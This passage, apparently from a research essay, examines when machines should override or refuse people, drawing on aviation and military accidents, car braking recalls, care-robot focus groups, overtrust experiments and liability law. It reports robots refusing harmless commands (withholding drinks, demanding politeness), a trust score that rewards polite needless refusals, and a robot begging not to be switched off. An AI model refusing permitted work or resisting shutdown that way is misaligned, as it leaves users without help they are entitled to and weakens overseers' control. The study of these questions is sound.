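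Every car in the study with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so some of the 49% may come from drivers braking in response to the warning rather than from the car overriding them. PARTS also had no data on whether emergency braking was switched on at the time of a crash.

Its lane-keeping results show the difference between warning and intervening more clearly. Cars that only warned drivers drifting out of their lane showed no significant reduction in crashes where a single vehicle left the road. Cars that could also steer back had 5.3% fewer. The benefit is small, but it suggests that intervening can prevent crashes that a warning does not.

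These systems also brake when they shouldn't. In May 2026, Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles in the United States because their software could brake earlier than drivers expected. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026) lists 376 reports, including four crashes in which another vehicle rear-ended the Hyundai, with four alleged injuries. Hyundai's remedy was to retune the software to brake when drivers expect, much as the Auto GCAS team had done for pilots.

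Honda's record is worse. By April 2024, NHTSA had received 1,294 complaints of needless braking in CR-Vs and Accords, and reports from all sources described 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system, and in April 2026 a jury sided with the company in a lawsuit over the system (Miami Herald). Three months later, American Honda's *Product Update* (2026) told dealers that "software programming issues" could cause unexpected deceleration in some of these cars. So the drivers who complained were not all mistaken, even though Honda won the lawsuit.

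Software updates can sharply reduce unexpected braking. NHTSA had about 300 reports of it in Teslas when it opened an investigation in 2022. It received 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The regulator closed the case, citing the low hazard and the drop in incidents.

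A rough calculation suggests that emergency braking does much more good than harm. If one in 200 of the recalled Hyundais would hit the vehicle ahead each year without it, a 49% reduction would prevent about 1,000 crashes a year. The four reported crashes happened over about 18 months. Even if the true number were 50 times higher, the system would still prevent far more crashes than it caused. But some of the people it harms, such as a driver hit from behind after a needless stop, might never have needed it.

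### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled with its nose high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

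On 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 21 degrees too high on Lion Air Flight 610, and MCAS pushed the nose down. The pilots raised it with the switches on their control columns, but a few seconds after they let go, MCAS pushed it down again. They countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The pilots had better evidence than the software, since they could see that the aircraft was not about to stall. But they did not know what system was overriding them, because Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. Boeing had assumed that a crew would recognize the problem and respond within about four seconds. A US House committee later found that one of Boeing's test pilots had needed more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

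A different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft the day before. They landed safely because they overrode the aircraft in time, using two cutout switches to turn off the electric motor that moves the stabilizer.

The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 also used those switches, on 10 March 2019. One of their sensors read 74.5 degrees and the other 15.3. By the time they cut the power, the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the manual stabilizer wheel. The power came back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

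Boeing's redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It pushes the nose down only once each time the nose rises too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the control column. American regulators let the aircraft fly again in November 2020.

### Qantas Flight 72

Using more than one sensor would not have been enough to prevent the Qantas Flight 72 accident. The Airbus A330 was cruising from Singapore to Perth on 7 October 2008 when its flight computers suddenly pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back on his stick, but at first the plane did not seem to respond. A second, smaller dive followed within minutes. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau counted 119 injured among the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. Many had not been wearing seat belts.

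The A330's computers compared three sources of data on the angle of the wing to the air. One source began sending brief false spikes. When the computers detected a spike, they used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. But if another spike arrived just as that period ended, they could treat it as real. This happened, and the computers pushed the nose down because the false reading indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling.

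The command lasted less than two seconds but threw people against the ceiling. Being able to cancel an intervention does little good if the harm comes before anyone can react. The investigators knew of no other dive caused by this flaw in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the related A340. Even extensive testing could easily have missed a fault that rare.

### Two Patriot shootdowns

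The American Patriot air-defence system tracks incoming aircraft and missiles, classifies them and recommends what to shoot down. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado jet returning to Kuwait as a missile that homes in on radars. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and fired, killing both airmen.

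The crew had the final say, but almost all their information came from the machine. They had about a minute to decide. The British board of inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot after the system displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to the defence analyst Paul Scharre, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready without meaning to authorize an attack. The officer did not realize that the battery was in automatic mode and would fire as soon as the launchers were ready.

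The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic and that crews had learned to trust the software. It recommended more human oversight. It also pointed out that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. This gave the system millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, so even a very low error rate could kill people.

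Having a person control the firing did not protect either aircraft. A program that checked the crew's orders against Patriot's own classification would not have protected them either, because that classification was wrong. The program would have needed separate evidence, such as data from another radar or the airspace plan, to catch the error.

### Would a refusing system have saved Iran Air 655?

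On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The cruiser's crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes after take-off, they shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Grimal and Pollard suggest that their robot rules of engagement, under which a machine checks an order before carrying it out, might have prevented the attack.

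The US Navy's investigation gives their claim some support. Crew members told the captain that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but the ship's computers recorded it climbing steadily. One operator reported a military identification code, but the recorded data contained only a code that civilian aircraft use. The crew misread displays from a system that was working correctly, the opposite of what happened with Patriot.

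A machine that compared the captain's order with this data could have told him that the target was climbing, which contradicted one of the main reasons for thinking that it was attacking. He had time to hear a short message. He might still have fired, as he did after somebody in the control room suggested that it might be a commercial aircraft. But a specific fact from the ship's own radar would have been harder to dismiss than a colleague's guess.

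The evidence is much weaker for a refusal that the captain could not override. Military aircraft can also transmit civilian codes, and a climbing aircraft can still attack. Fourteen months before Iran Air 655 was shot down, an Iraqi jet fired two missiles at the frigate USS *Stark*, whose crew did not shoot back, and 37 sailors died. A machine that refused whenever a target might be civilian could have prevented the shootdown, but it could also stop a crew from defending its ship against an attack like the one on the *Stark*. Grimal and Pollard's claim is plausible for a passive refusal, which would have given the captain the missing fact and left him to decide.

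### Shared control in wheelchairs and robot arms

Assistive robots have no comparable public record of accidents, so the evidence comes from small trials. In a study published in 2012, Tom Carlson and Yiannis Demiris tested a powered wheelchair that predicts where its driver wants to go and adjusts the joystick signal when needed. Participants drove a set route while doing a second task. They had multiple collisions when driving without help, and the adjustments made their driving safer and let them pay less attention to it. The study is good evidence that steering corrections can help people who are trying to get through a doorway without hitting it. It did not test what happens when the driver wants to go somewhere the chair has not predicted.

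In a 2013 study, Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa tested a robot arm that people operated remotely. The robot guessed which object a person was reaching for and helped either timidly or aggressively, with aggressive help taking over more of the movement. Aggressive help worked well on hard tasks when the guess was right. When the guess was wrong, people did better with timid help because they had less to fight against. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded that the amount of help should depend on how confident the robot is in its guess.

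People can be less satisfied with a robot even when it saves them effort. Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues (2012) had people with spinal cord injuries pick up objects with a wheelchair-mounted arm, which some controlled manually and others let work by itself. The automatic mode took less effort, but people who used the manual mode were more satisfied. This fits Ratzka's view that people who need physical help still want to direct it. A trial that measured only collisions or effort would have missed this difference in satisfaction.

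### Features that separate the good cases from the bad

A narrow purpose makes a system easier to test, but it does not make it safe. The successful systems have narrow purposes, with Auto GCAS preventing crashes into the ground and emergency braking preventing collisions. MCAS had one too, which was to adjust the aircraft's handling in one unusual situation. The successful systems differ from MCAS more in how they handle doubtful evidence and in what happens when they are wrong.

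| System | Check on its sensors | Effect of a mistaken intervention | How a person could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto GCAS | Switches off if it cannot verify a sensor | Pulls the aircraft away from the ground | A switch or a hard push on the stick |
| Honda's emergency braking | No public account of how it resolves doubt | Slows the car, so the one behind may hit it | A button that turns the system off |
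| Original MCAS | One sensor, with no comparison | Pushes the nose down again and again | Cutout switches, but the manual did not mention MCAS |
| A330 flight computers | Three sources, with a flaw in the comparison | Pushes the nose down for up to two seconds | The captain's stick, with no effect at first |

Redundant sensors help only if the machine responds sensibly when they disagree. Auto GCAS, like the redesigned MCAS, stops intervening when its data are unreliable, which leaves control with a pilot who is usually competent. The same rule would be less useful for a robot guide, because its user may depend on it for the information that is now in doubt. The robot should stop at the kerb and tell the user that its sensors are unreliable.

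Intervening late also helps, because the machine has more evidence by then and the person has had more time to deal with the danger alone. Hyundai's cars braked too early for their drivers, and the Patriot crew fired at a track that might soon have looked different. But a late intervention has to be strong, and a slow machine may not be capable of one. A civilian aircraft cannot pull up as sharply as an F-16, although it can often turn away instead.

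The effect of a mistaken override may matter most. An unnecessary pull-up usually leaves an F-16 with more room below it, whereas an unnecessary push from MCAS drove an airliner towards the ground. For a wheelchair on a pavement, stopping unnecessarily is usually safer than failing to stop, but not in the middle of a road. An armed drone puts someone at risk whether it wrongly fires or wrongly holds fire. The good record of emergency braking is therefore much better evidence for a wheelchair that stops at kerbs than for a weapon that refuses to fire.

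A way to cancel is useful only if the person knows about it and has time to use it. The Lion Air crew did not know about theirs, and the Qantas captain had too little time. A cancel control can also be too easy to use, as the Auto GCAS team found when pilots lost hundreds of feet of altitude because of brief stick movements.

### Harms that nobody counts

These cases cannot show whether machines or people make better decisions overall, because investigators count successes and failures differently. A crash that kills 189 people leads to a long inquiry, but when a pilot switches off a faulty system, the only record may be in a maintenance log. PARTS estimated prevented crashes by comparing large groups of cars, whereas NHTSA learned about false braking mostly from owners and manufacturers. Some owners never complain, and others complain only after reading about a recall.

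The military record has a larger gap. The shooting down of Iran Air 655 is well known, but no public count exists of how often crews correctly held fire after a computer labelled an airliner hostile, or of how often they wrongly held fire and nothing happened. Without both counts, nobody can calculate how often people improve on a weapon's recommendation.

Nearly all these machines intervened to prevent an accident. None refused an order on legal or moral grounds, so these cases provide little evidence of how a machine would judge proportionality or an unwise request for a cigarette.

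Better records would settle more of the dispute. Manufacturers could log every intervention, including the sensor readings, whether the person resisted or cancelled it, and what happened next. They would also need to log near misses in which the machine did nothing, and the total hours of use, so that researchers could calculate rates. Hyundai used data transmitted from its cars to investigate the braking complaints, so part of the equipment already exists. For weapons, militaries could keep the same kind of log for every recommendation to attack, whether or not a person accepted it.

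Reviewers would then have to judge from the logs which interventions were right. They should see only the information available to the machine and the person at the time, not the outcome, because a decision that preceded a crash tends to look wrong in hindsight. If they found that people who cancelled an intervention were usually right, designers would have a strong reason to make cancelling easier. If most of those people were wrong, as the pilots in the early Auto GCAS tests were when they moved the stick, designers would have a reason to require a more deliberate action.

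## How people respond when a robot says no

Logs record when a user cancels a robot's intervention, but not whether she understood it, resented it or pressed the button out of habit. Researchers have tried to find out by asking people about imaginary robots and by watching how they treat real ones in laboratories. The results matter most for refusals that users can override, because these work well only if users override them only when the robot is wrong.

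### Louis and his falls

The largest set of interviews comes from ACCOMPANY, the project for which Sorell and Draper ranked autonomy above their other five values. *Ethical values and social care robots for older people* (Draper and Sorell, 2016) examines whether potential users agreed, using 21 focus groups with 123 people in France, the Netherlands and the UK. The participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers (mostly relatives) and 38 paid carers, and they discussed four fictional users of the Care-O-bot.

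One of these users, Louis, is 75 and falls about once a week. He can usually get up with the robot's help, but recently he lay on the floor for several hours and developed a bladder infection. His daughters-in-law took turns looking after him until he recovered. They want the robot to alert them whenever he falls, but he does not want them rushing over each time.

Sorell and Draper's ranking seems to favour Louis, but the predominant feeling in every group was that the robot should call for help whatever he wished. The usual compromise was to give him time to get up first, and one Dutch carer suggested waiting until he had been in the same spot for ten minutes. Louis could adjust the delay within narrow limits and choose whom the robot called, but he could not switch the alert off. In effect, the groups wanted the robot's refusal to be final only if he ordered it never to call anyone.

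Some participants found it odd that a carer, even a robot, could be present and do nothing. Others considered the burden on the family and paid staff. One British carer would have told Louis that accepting the alert was "the bare minimum" if he wanted support at home. The burden on others could justify an alert even for someone with an absolute right to risk his own health.

The groups agreed less about Louis's online poker, which his daughters-in-law also want to stop. Many thought he could spend his money as he liked. Some would let the family block the gambling site on the robot, because he could still gamble in other ways. By that reasoning, a refusal is harder to justify when the robot is the user's only way to do something, as a wheelchair often is for getting around.

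### A drink from the kitchen and a robot that wants a "please"

In *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey*, Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016) report what the same groups thought about Marie, a 78-year-old whose leg ulcers would heal better if she moved around. They asked the groups whether the robot should refuse to bring Marie drinks so that she would walk to the kitchen with it.

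Most of the older people thought the user should stay in control, even if she chose badly. Some worried that Marie would go without a drink and become dehydrated. Informal carers also disliked a refusal that could put her at risk. Paid carers generally defended her right to decide, but some wanted the robot to be able to override a user's wishes in certain cases, usually for safety. They had also seen clients stop doing things for themselves because somebody else was there to do them.

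Bedaf and colleagues take that last concern seriously, since a robot that fetches everything may leave Marie less able to live alone. But they conclude that the robot would have to give in before she came to harm, so if Marie knew this, she could wait until it did.

Some older participants who wanted the user in charge also thought she should honour any agreement she had made when the robot arrived. "You have chosen yourself to have that thing in your house," one said. Bedaf and colleagues call these views inconsistent, but they are compatible if she agreed willingly. But Marie's story does not mention any agreement, so the participants were assuming one.

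Nina, another of the invented users, has been rude to her daughter and her cleaners since a stroke. Her robot withholds help until she says please and thank you. Draper, Sorell and colleagues describe how the older people reacted in *What asking potential users about ethical values adds to our understanding*. In most groups there was at least some support for letting Nina be as rude to the robot as she liked, and one British participant called the programming "infantilising". The Dutch groups valued politeness more and were more willing to accept the programming, but only ten older people took part in the Netherlands, so the difference may reflect who happened to attend.

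Nina's robot refuses harmless commands in order to improve how she treats other people. By the definitions used for the guide robot and the drone, these are all false refusals, even if her daughter might welcome the results.

### What carers expect of older people

When the people in a story disagreed, older participants tended to look for a compromise. Informal carers relied on persuasion, while paid carers relied on negotiation and were the least willing to settle a conflict in the older person's favour.

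In *Ethical Dimensions of Human-Robot Interactions in the Care of Older People*, Draper, Sorell and colleagues (2014) found that both groups of carers expected older people to dislike new technology and resist a robot, but the older people themselves showed little such reluctance. This is a good reason not to let carers speak for users when designers decide what a robot may refuse. The contrast may be exaggerated, though, because 34 of the 55 older people had already taken part in the project's tests or discussions, and people who dislike robots are less likely to volunteer.

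Participants also saw persuasion as a human skill that a robot lacked. Some approved of relatives being quite devious in their persuasion, such as by opening an internet forum "by accident" so that a lonely man would see it. Now that robots can converse, a user may have more reason to worry about a robot that talks her out of an order than about one that refuses and cannot explain why.

Draper and Sorell did not count how many people held each view, so their results cannot show what share of older people would accept a refusal. Women made up 79% of the participants, and in some groups a few dominant speakers drowned out the others. Above all, no participant had lived with a robot that refused them. Someone who approved of Louis's alert in a discussion might still unplug a robot that called her own daughter twice in a week.

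### Emma's drink and who owns the robot

Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink?* (2015) describes a poll by the Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, that drew 325 responses. The poll concerned Emma, a 68-year-old alcoholic who cannot fetch things for herself and whose doctor has advised her to stop drinking. More than three-quarters of respondents said a household robot should bring her alcohol at least some of the time if she owned the robot, but fewer than half said so if someone else owned it. Answers followed the same pattern for Jack, a severely obese man who asks for junk food after a stroke.

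In the poll, almost half of those who thought the robot should always obey a patient who owned it thought it should never obey a patient who did not. Yet respondents split evenly when asked directly whether the robot's decision should depend on who owned it.

Following this intuition would let people who can afford a robot drink, but not people who depend on one from a hospital or an insurer, although both groups presumably have the same right to risk their own health. A better reason for limiting a hospital's robot is that the hospital, like a nurse, may decline to take part in harming a patient. But that reason is weaker if Emma has no other way to get a drink.

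Most respondents probably already followed robotics, so the percentages may not hold for the public or for people who need care. Their answers to the cases also differed from their answers to the direct question, which suggests that many had no settled view. One respondent proposed that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey, which is an overridable refusal.

### Robots that protest

A robot that objects to an order may make its user reluctant to insist. In *Actions Speak Louder Than Looks*, Briggs, Gessell and colleagues (2014) had people give a command to a small robot that protested aloud. Whether the robot was humanoid made no significant difference to how people behaved or how much agency they thought it had. In a follow-up, *When Robots Object*, Briggs, McConnell and Scheutz found evidence that a protest in words can be useful even if the robot does not speak them. Designers may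 therefore not need to give a robot a human face or voice for people to take its objections seriously.

Pleading also affects people. In a 2007 experiment by Christoph Bartneck, a talking, catlike robot begged participants not to switch it off while a scientist insisted that they do. All of them eventually did, though not easily, according to Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*. More recently, Marieke Wieringa of Radboud University asked people to shake a robot violently, and they were more likely to feel guilty if it cried or widened its eyes in apparent sadness (Popular Science's *Researchers tortured robots to test the limits of human empathy*).

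These experiments suggest a way for designers to misuse refusal, although they were not about dangerous commands. A guide robot that whimpers at the kerb gives its user no more information about the traffic than a silent one, but she may find it harder to overrule. Bartneck's result shows that the person at the switch may be doing what someone else wants. If a relative stands over a user and tells her to insist, the override may not be her own choice.

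### The wording of a refusal

*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, December 2025) studied how people judge different refusals. The 54 participants, mostly young and based in Ukraine, read ten stories in which someone gives a robot a risky order. In one, a supervisor tells it to carry a crate that exceeds its rated capacity. In each story's ending, chosen at random, the robot obeyed, refused and expressed concern, or refused and offered a safer alternative, such as fetching a dolly for the crate.

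On a seven-point scale, participants rated their trust in the obedient robot at 2.84 on average, compared with 6.11 for the robot that refused with concern and 6.20 for the one that refused and offered an alternative. People clearly preferred a robot that refused an obviously dangerous order. But every order was dangerous, so the study did not test how a mistaken refusal affects trust. It also had no blunt refusal for comparison, so it cannot show how much the wording helped.

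Kuzmenko and Shvai then used the ratings to help build a simulation for training robots. In one comparison, a trained program reached an average simulated trust of 0.98 out of 1, although 22% of its refusals were unjustified. A simple rule that refused above a fixed level of risk scored only 0.26, although just 9% of its refusals were unjustified. The rule's low score is partly explained by the fact that it allowed far more harm. But the trust formula also rewards the robot for explaining a refusal and never penalizes it for refusing a harmless command. A designer who relied on that score could end up with a robot that explains itself politely but frustrates its users by refusing harmless commands.

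### A tool that works against its user

A handheld robot can resist its user without saying anything. In *Rebellion and Obedience* (Stolzenwald and Mayol-Cuevas, 2019), people copied a pattern of blocks on a large screen, using a handheld robot whose tip could move by itself. The robot tracked their eyes to predict which block or space they wanted next. In one round it moved to the predicted choice, in another it moved to the option they seemed least likely to want, and in a third it chose at random.

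The 18 people in the analysis reported significantly more frustration when the robot worked against them than when it followed them. They completed blocks at about the same rate in both cases, although a study this small could easily miss a moderate difference. One participant disliked the rebellious robot because it "does its own thing", but another found the task easier with it because "I did not have to think much".

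The robot had no good reason to resist, because the user's choice was as valid as its own. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* explains that the researchers frustrated people on purpose, to confirm that the robot had predicted their intentions correctly. The experiment therefore shows how people feel about pointless resistance. They might be grateful for useful resistance, such as a drill that stops them from hitting a pipe, at least once they know the reason for it.

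### Deferring to a machine that is wrong

The participant who stopped thinking illustrates automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine even when one's own judgement is better. But people do not always defer to robots. *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025) reviews mixed findings on robots in positions of authority. In one study, people obeyed a robot security guard more often if it seemed more human to them. In another, they were less willing to comply with punishments from a robot. In a third, they complied more with a robot that had no authority.

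In the best-known example of overtrust, which Paul Robinette, Ayanna Howard and Alan Wagner described in 2016, people followed a faulty robot during a mock evacuation. People in a staged emergency may assume that the experimenters would not let a robot lead them into danger, so they might be warier in a real fire.

Wagner later worked on *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), in which 135 people played the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 rounds, eight images flashed for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could change the answer before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had described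 itself as fallible and stressed that the decision was the participant's.

When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3% of the time and went against their first judgement on whether to kill 61.9% of the time. Their accuracy in those rounds fell to 53.8%, from 72.1% for first answers overall. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference. A second experiment, with 423 people according to the Houston Herald, varied how humanlike a virtual robot was. People trusted the most humanlike version slightly more, but they again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed.

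People deferred somewhat selectively. If first answers were as accurate as usual in the rounds with disagreement, the figures imply that people abandoned about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. Those who kept their answer had been more confident in it than those who switched, averaging 66 out of 100 compared with 49. People were also less likely to switch if they had first identified civilians, so they gave way more readily when the robot's answer favored sparing the target than when it favored attacking. That is encouraging for a drone that warns an officer about civilians, but an enemy who fools the drone may also get the officer to hold fire.

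Participants could not know that the advice was random, and nobody told them whether they had been right. If the robot had judged independently and as accurately as they did, each side would have been equally likely to be right when they disagreed, and switching would not have lowered participants' accuracy on average. Their mistake was to treat an unknown adviser as that reliable. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to model real military targeting, and an officer who knew a system's past errors might defer less.

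### What nine countries think of military AI

Researchers have mostly surveyed people about weapons that attack, not weapons that refuse, so the public's apparent preference for human control may not extend to refusal. For *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,000 people in each of nine countries in January 2026 (China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the UK and the US). Respondents rated from 1 to 7 how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

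The autonomous defence system got the lowest rating in every country, but its average fell below the middle of the scale only in the UK, at 3.89. Support for military uses of AI was much higher among people who saw AI as beneficial to society, and also higher, though by less, among people who were readier to use military force. Moral opposition to machines that decide on life and death predicted lower support for the autonomous system, but not for the six uses taken together.

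None of the six questions describes a weapon that refuses an order. A respondent who dislikes a machine that kills without human approval might welcome one that blocks an unlawful strike, or might object to any machine that overrules an officer. The survey also did not include people in Ukraine, Russia and Israel, whose views may be shaped more by experience of war. A survey could measure opinion on refusal by describing the drone and the building full of civilians, then varying whether the officer can override the drone and whether the drone turns out to be right.

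### Is a human override a real safeguard?

An override protects people if they use it more often against wrong refusals than against right ones. In the earlier worked example, the user insisted on 95% of the harmless commands the robot refused and 20% of the harmful ones. Holbrook's participants were much less selective. They kept about 47% of their correct answers and 28% of their wrong ones.

If users responded to refusals in the same way, overridable refusal would be the best policy only when between about 0.4% and 0.9% of commands were harmful, instead of between 0.03% and 2.4%. Below that range the robot should obey, and above it refusals should be final. These numbers are only a rough guide, because remembering a briefly marked image is very different from deciding whether to cross a road.

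People can also defer too little, like the civilian pilots who switch off systems with too many false alarms. The same person could defer to a new robot and ignore it six months later. The override is probably most reliable when the user has her own evidence, as a woman does at a kerb she goes down every morning, and least reliable when nearly everything she knows about the situation comes from the robot.

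Researchers could test this in a six-month field study. They would lend robots with refusals users can override to 100 people who need help at home, and vary at random what a user must do to insist, such as repeat the order, give a reason or wait ten seconds. If each person gave 40 commands a day and one in 1,000 was harmful, the study would cover about 720,000 commands, about 720 of them harmful. Robots with the error rates in the worked example would rightly refuse about 684 of those, enough to measure how often people insist when they should not. They would also wrongly refuse each user about four times a day, so the researchers should record who switches the refusals off or sends the robot back. The researchers would have to stage harmless imitations of serious dangers, such as a stove that looks hot but is cold.

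If users in the sixth month still overrode most of the robot's mistaken refusals and few of its correct ones, the case for giving them the final say would be much stronger. If they overrode both about equally often, their decisions would be little better than chance, although some would still want the final say in order to stay in charge. Armies could run a similar test in exercises, with experienced officers who know how often the system errs and learn after each decision whether they were right. Some officers should commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's, and others should see the machine's first, because an officer who has not yet formed a view may have no basis for questioning it.

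## Who may overrule a refusal, and who answers for it

Designers have to decide which refusals a user may reverse, and courts have to decide who pays when somebody gets hurt. Slavkovik and colleagues propose a compromise in which the robot gives a reason for every refusal, and the reason determines whether the user may insist. A user who insists accepts liability for the result.

### Which refusals a user may reverse

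| The robot refuses because the command is | May the user insist? |
|---|---|
| Impossible to carry out | No |
| Dangerous to the user | Yes |
| Dangerous to the surroundings, including other people | No |
| Dangerous to the robot | In an emergency |
| Unethical | Yes |
| Antisocial | Yes |
| Illegal | Yes |
| Inefficient | In an emergency |

An example of the last reason is a cleaning robot that leaves a spill alone because another robot will clean that floor later.

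The robot has to justify each kind of refusal differently. If it could not do the task, it reports what it tried and what happened. If the task is unsafe, it gives a safety analysis. If the task breaks a rule, it names the rule and explains why the rule exists. To override the refusal, the user must prove that they have the authority to do so and accept liability. That is enough when the refusal concerns safety or efficiency, but a user who wants to break a legal or moral rule must also argue their case with the robot in a structured dialogue.

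Suppose a robot taxi declines to make an illegal U-turn on the way to a hospital. It might explain that oncoming drivers will not expect the turn. If the passenger shows that she hired the taxi, explains the emergency and accepts liability, the taxi turns. If the police stop it, she should pay the fine. Slavkovik and colleagues defend this by arguing that machines are tools that extend a person's will, so people should be able to make one break a rule if they understand what they are doing and answer for it.

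### The crossing, the surgeon and the drone

The table allows the guide robot's user to insist on crossing in front of the car, but the paper's discussion of that example does not. The conflict mostly disappears if the robot's refusal is final only until the car has passed, because before then she has no time to weigh the reason and accept liability. If the robot still refuses when the road is empty, for example because of a dirty sensor, she has time to listen to its reason and should be able to overrule it.

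Another of their examples, meant to illustrate danger to the user, is harder to fit into the table. A medical robot refuses a risky operation that the surgeon considers necessary, but the surgeon is the user and the danger is to the patient. If the table is taken literally, the patient counts as part of the surroundings and the surgeon is not allowed to insist, even if the patient has agreed to the risk. A better test would depend on who bears the risk and whether that person has accepted it.

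Letting users insist on illegal acts causes the most trouble. It seems reasonable for a U-turn on an empty street, but many laws exist to protect people other than the user. Phishing emails put nobody in physical danger, so the robot's objection to sending them is legal and moral, and according to the table, the user may insist. The people who lose their savings never agreed to this, and the user's acceptance of liability will not help them much if nobody can find the user or the money is gone.

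The table's rules conflict when applied to war. An officer may insist on an order that is illegal but not on one that endangers the surroundings, and a strike on a building full of civilians is both. If the rule on illegality takes precedence, an officer can commit a war crime by accepting liability for it. If the rule on danger takes precedence, the drone can permanently refuse lawful strikes too, because nearly every strike endangers someone nearby.

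Both problems come from treating "illegal" as one category. A user could be free to insist on breaking a rule that protects only the user, such as a seat belt law. If the rule protects others, the user should need their consent or a legal exception, such as one for emergencies. For weapons, "dangerous to the surroundings" would have to cover only unlawful harm, but the drone would still have the final say on proportionality, which it may judge badly. It would be safer to make refusals final only for manifestly unlawful orders and to send doubtful orders to a second officer.

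### What passes to the person who insists

Making people answer for their overrides seems fair, but accepting liability cannot achieve everything Slavkovik and colleagues want it to. Suppose a wheelchair refuses to go down a steep kerb, its user insists, and the battery catches fire on the way down. The chair had warned her about tipping over, so she accepted only that risk, and the manufacturer should still answer for the battery.

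Her acceptance also cannot bind anyone else. If the brakes fail and the chair hits a child, the child's parents have not given up any claim against the manufacturer. European product-liability law also does not let a manufacturer contract out of its liability to an injured person, although a court may reduce the compensation if that person was partly at fault. Pressing a button marked "I accept liability" might therefore help show that the user knew about a danger, but it would not protect the manufacturer of a defective chair.

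A full transfer of liability would also reward manufacturers for needless refusals. In the earlier worked example, the robot wrongly refused 10% of harmless commands. If the manufacturer raised that to 50%, the user would override nearly all the refusals, so the robot would do almost as much work as before, but she would now carry the liability for half of it. To prevent this, the law could make an override count against the user only if the robot gave a specific reason for refusing and the harm it warned of occurred.

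Finally, some people can press the button but cannot accept liability. A user with dementia may lack the capacity to accept it, and a user under threat from a visitor has not freely agreed to it.

### The user, the owner and the manufacturer

The robot cannot answer for its own mistakes. *Law at the Speed of AI* cites a 2024 Canadian case in which a tribunal rejected an airline's argument that its chatbot was responsible for what it had told a customer. Somebody with a legal identity and, preferably, the money to pay compensation has to answer instead.

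If a robot obeys a harmful command it should have refused, responsibility depends on who could have prevented the harm. A user who ordered her wheelchair forward without seeing the kerb has done nothing wrong. The manufacturer may be at fault if the sensors should have detected the kerb, and a care company that owns the chair may be at fault if it never had the sensors cleaned. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the new EU Product Liability Directive judges whether a product is defective partly by its reasonably foreseeable use and its ability to keep learning after sale. A manufacturer that advertises a chair that stops at kerbs can foresee that users will no longer look for them.

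This could discourage manufacturers from adding refusals, since nobody expects an ordinary wheelchair to notice a kerb. Courts could reduce the problem by judging a chair against what its manufacturer promised and what similar chairs can do, rather than against a chair that never makes mistakes.

When a robot wrongly refuses, the user often has no claim. Product liability mainly covers death, injury and damage to property, so it doesn't help a woman who misses her bus because of a refusal. She could claim if a guide robot stopped in the middle of a road and a car hit her, but such cases are unusual. Ordinary liability therefore gives manufacturers little incentive to avoid needless refusals, and supporters of the user's final say have good reason to want overrides written into law.

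### European rules and their starting dates

Most of the European rules that bear on such robots did not yet apply in early December 2026.

| Rules | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems in listed uses such as hiring | 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems inside regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

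The machinery date comes from the Northern Ireland Assembly, and the dates for the AI Act come from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. The EU postponed the high-risk rules partly because its standards bodies had missed two deadlines, and by October those bodies had published only one of the standards that manufacturers need. The amendment postponing the rules took effect on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

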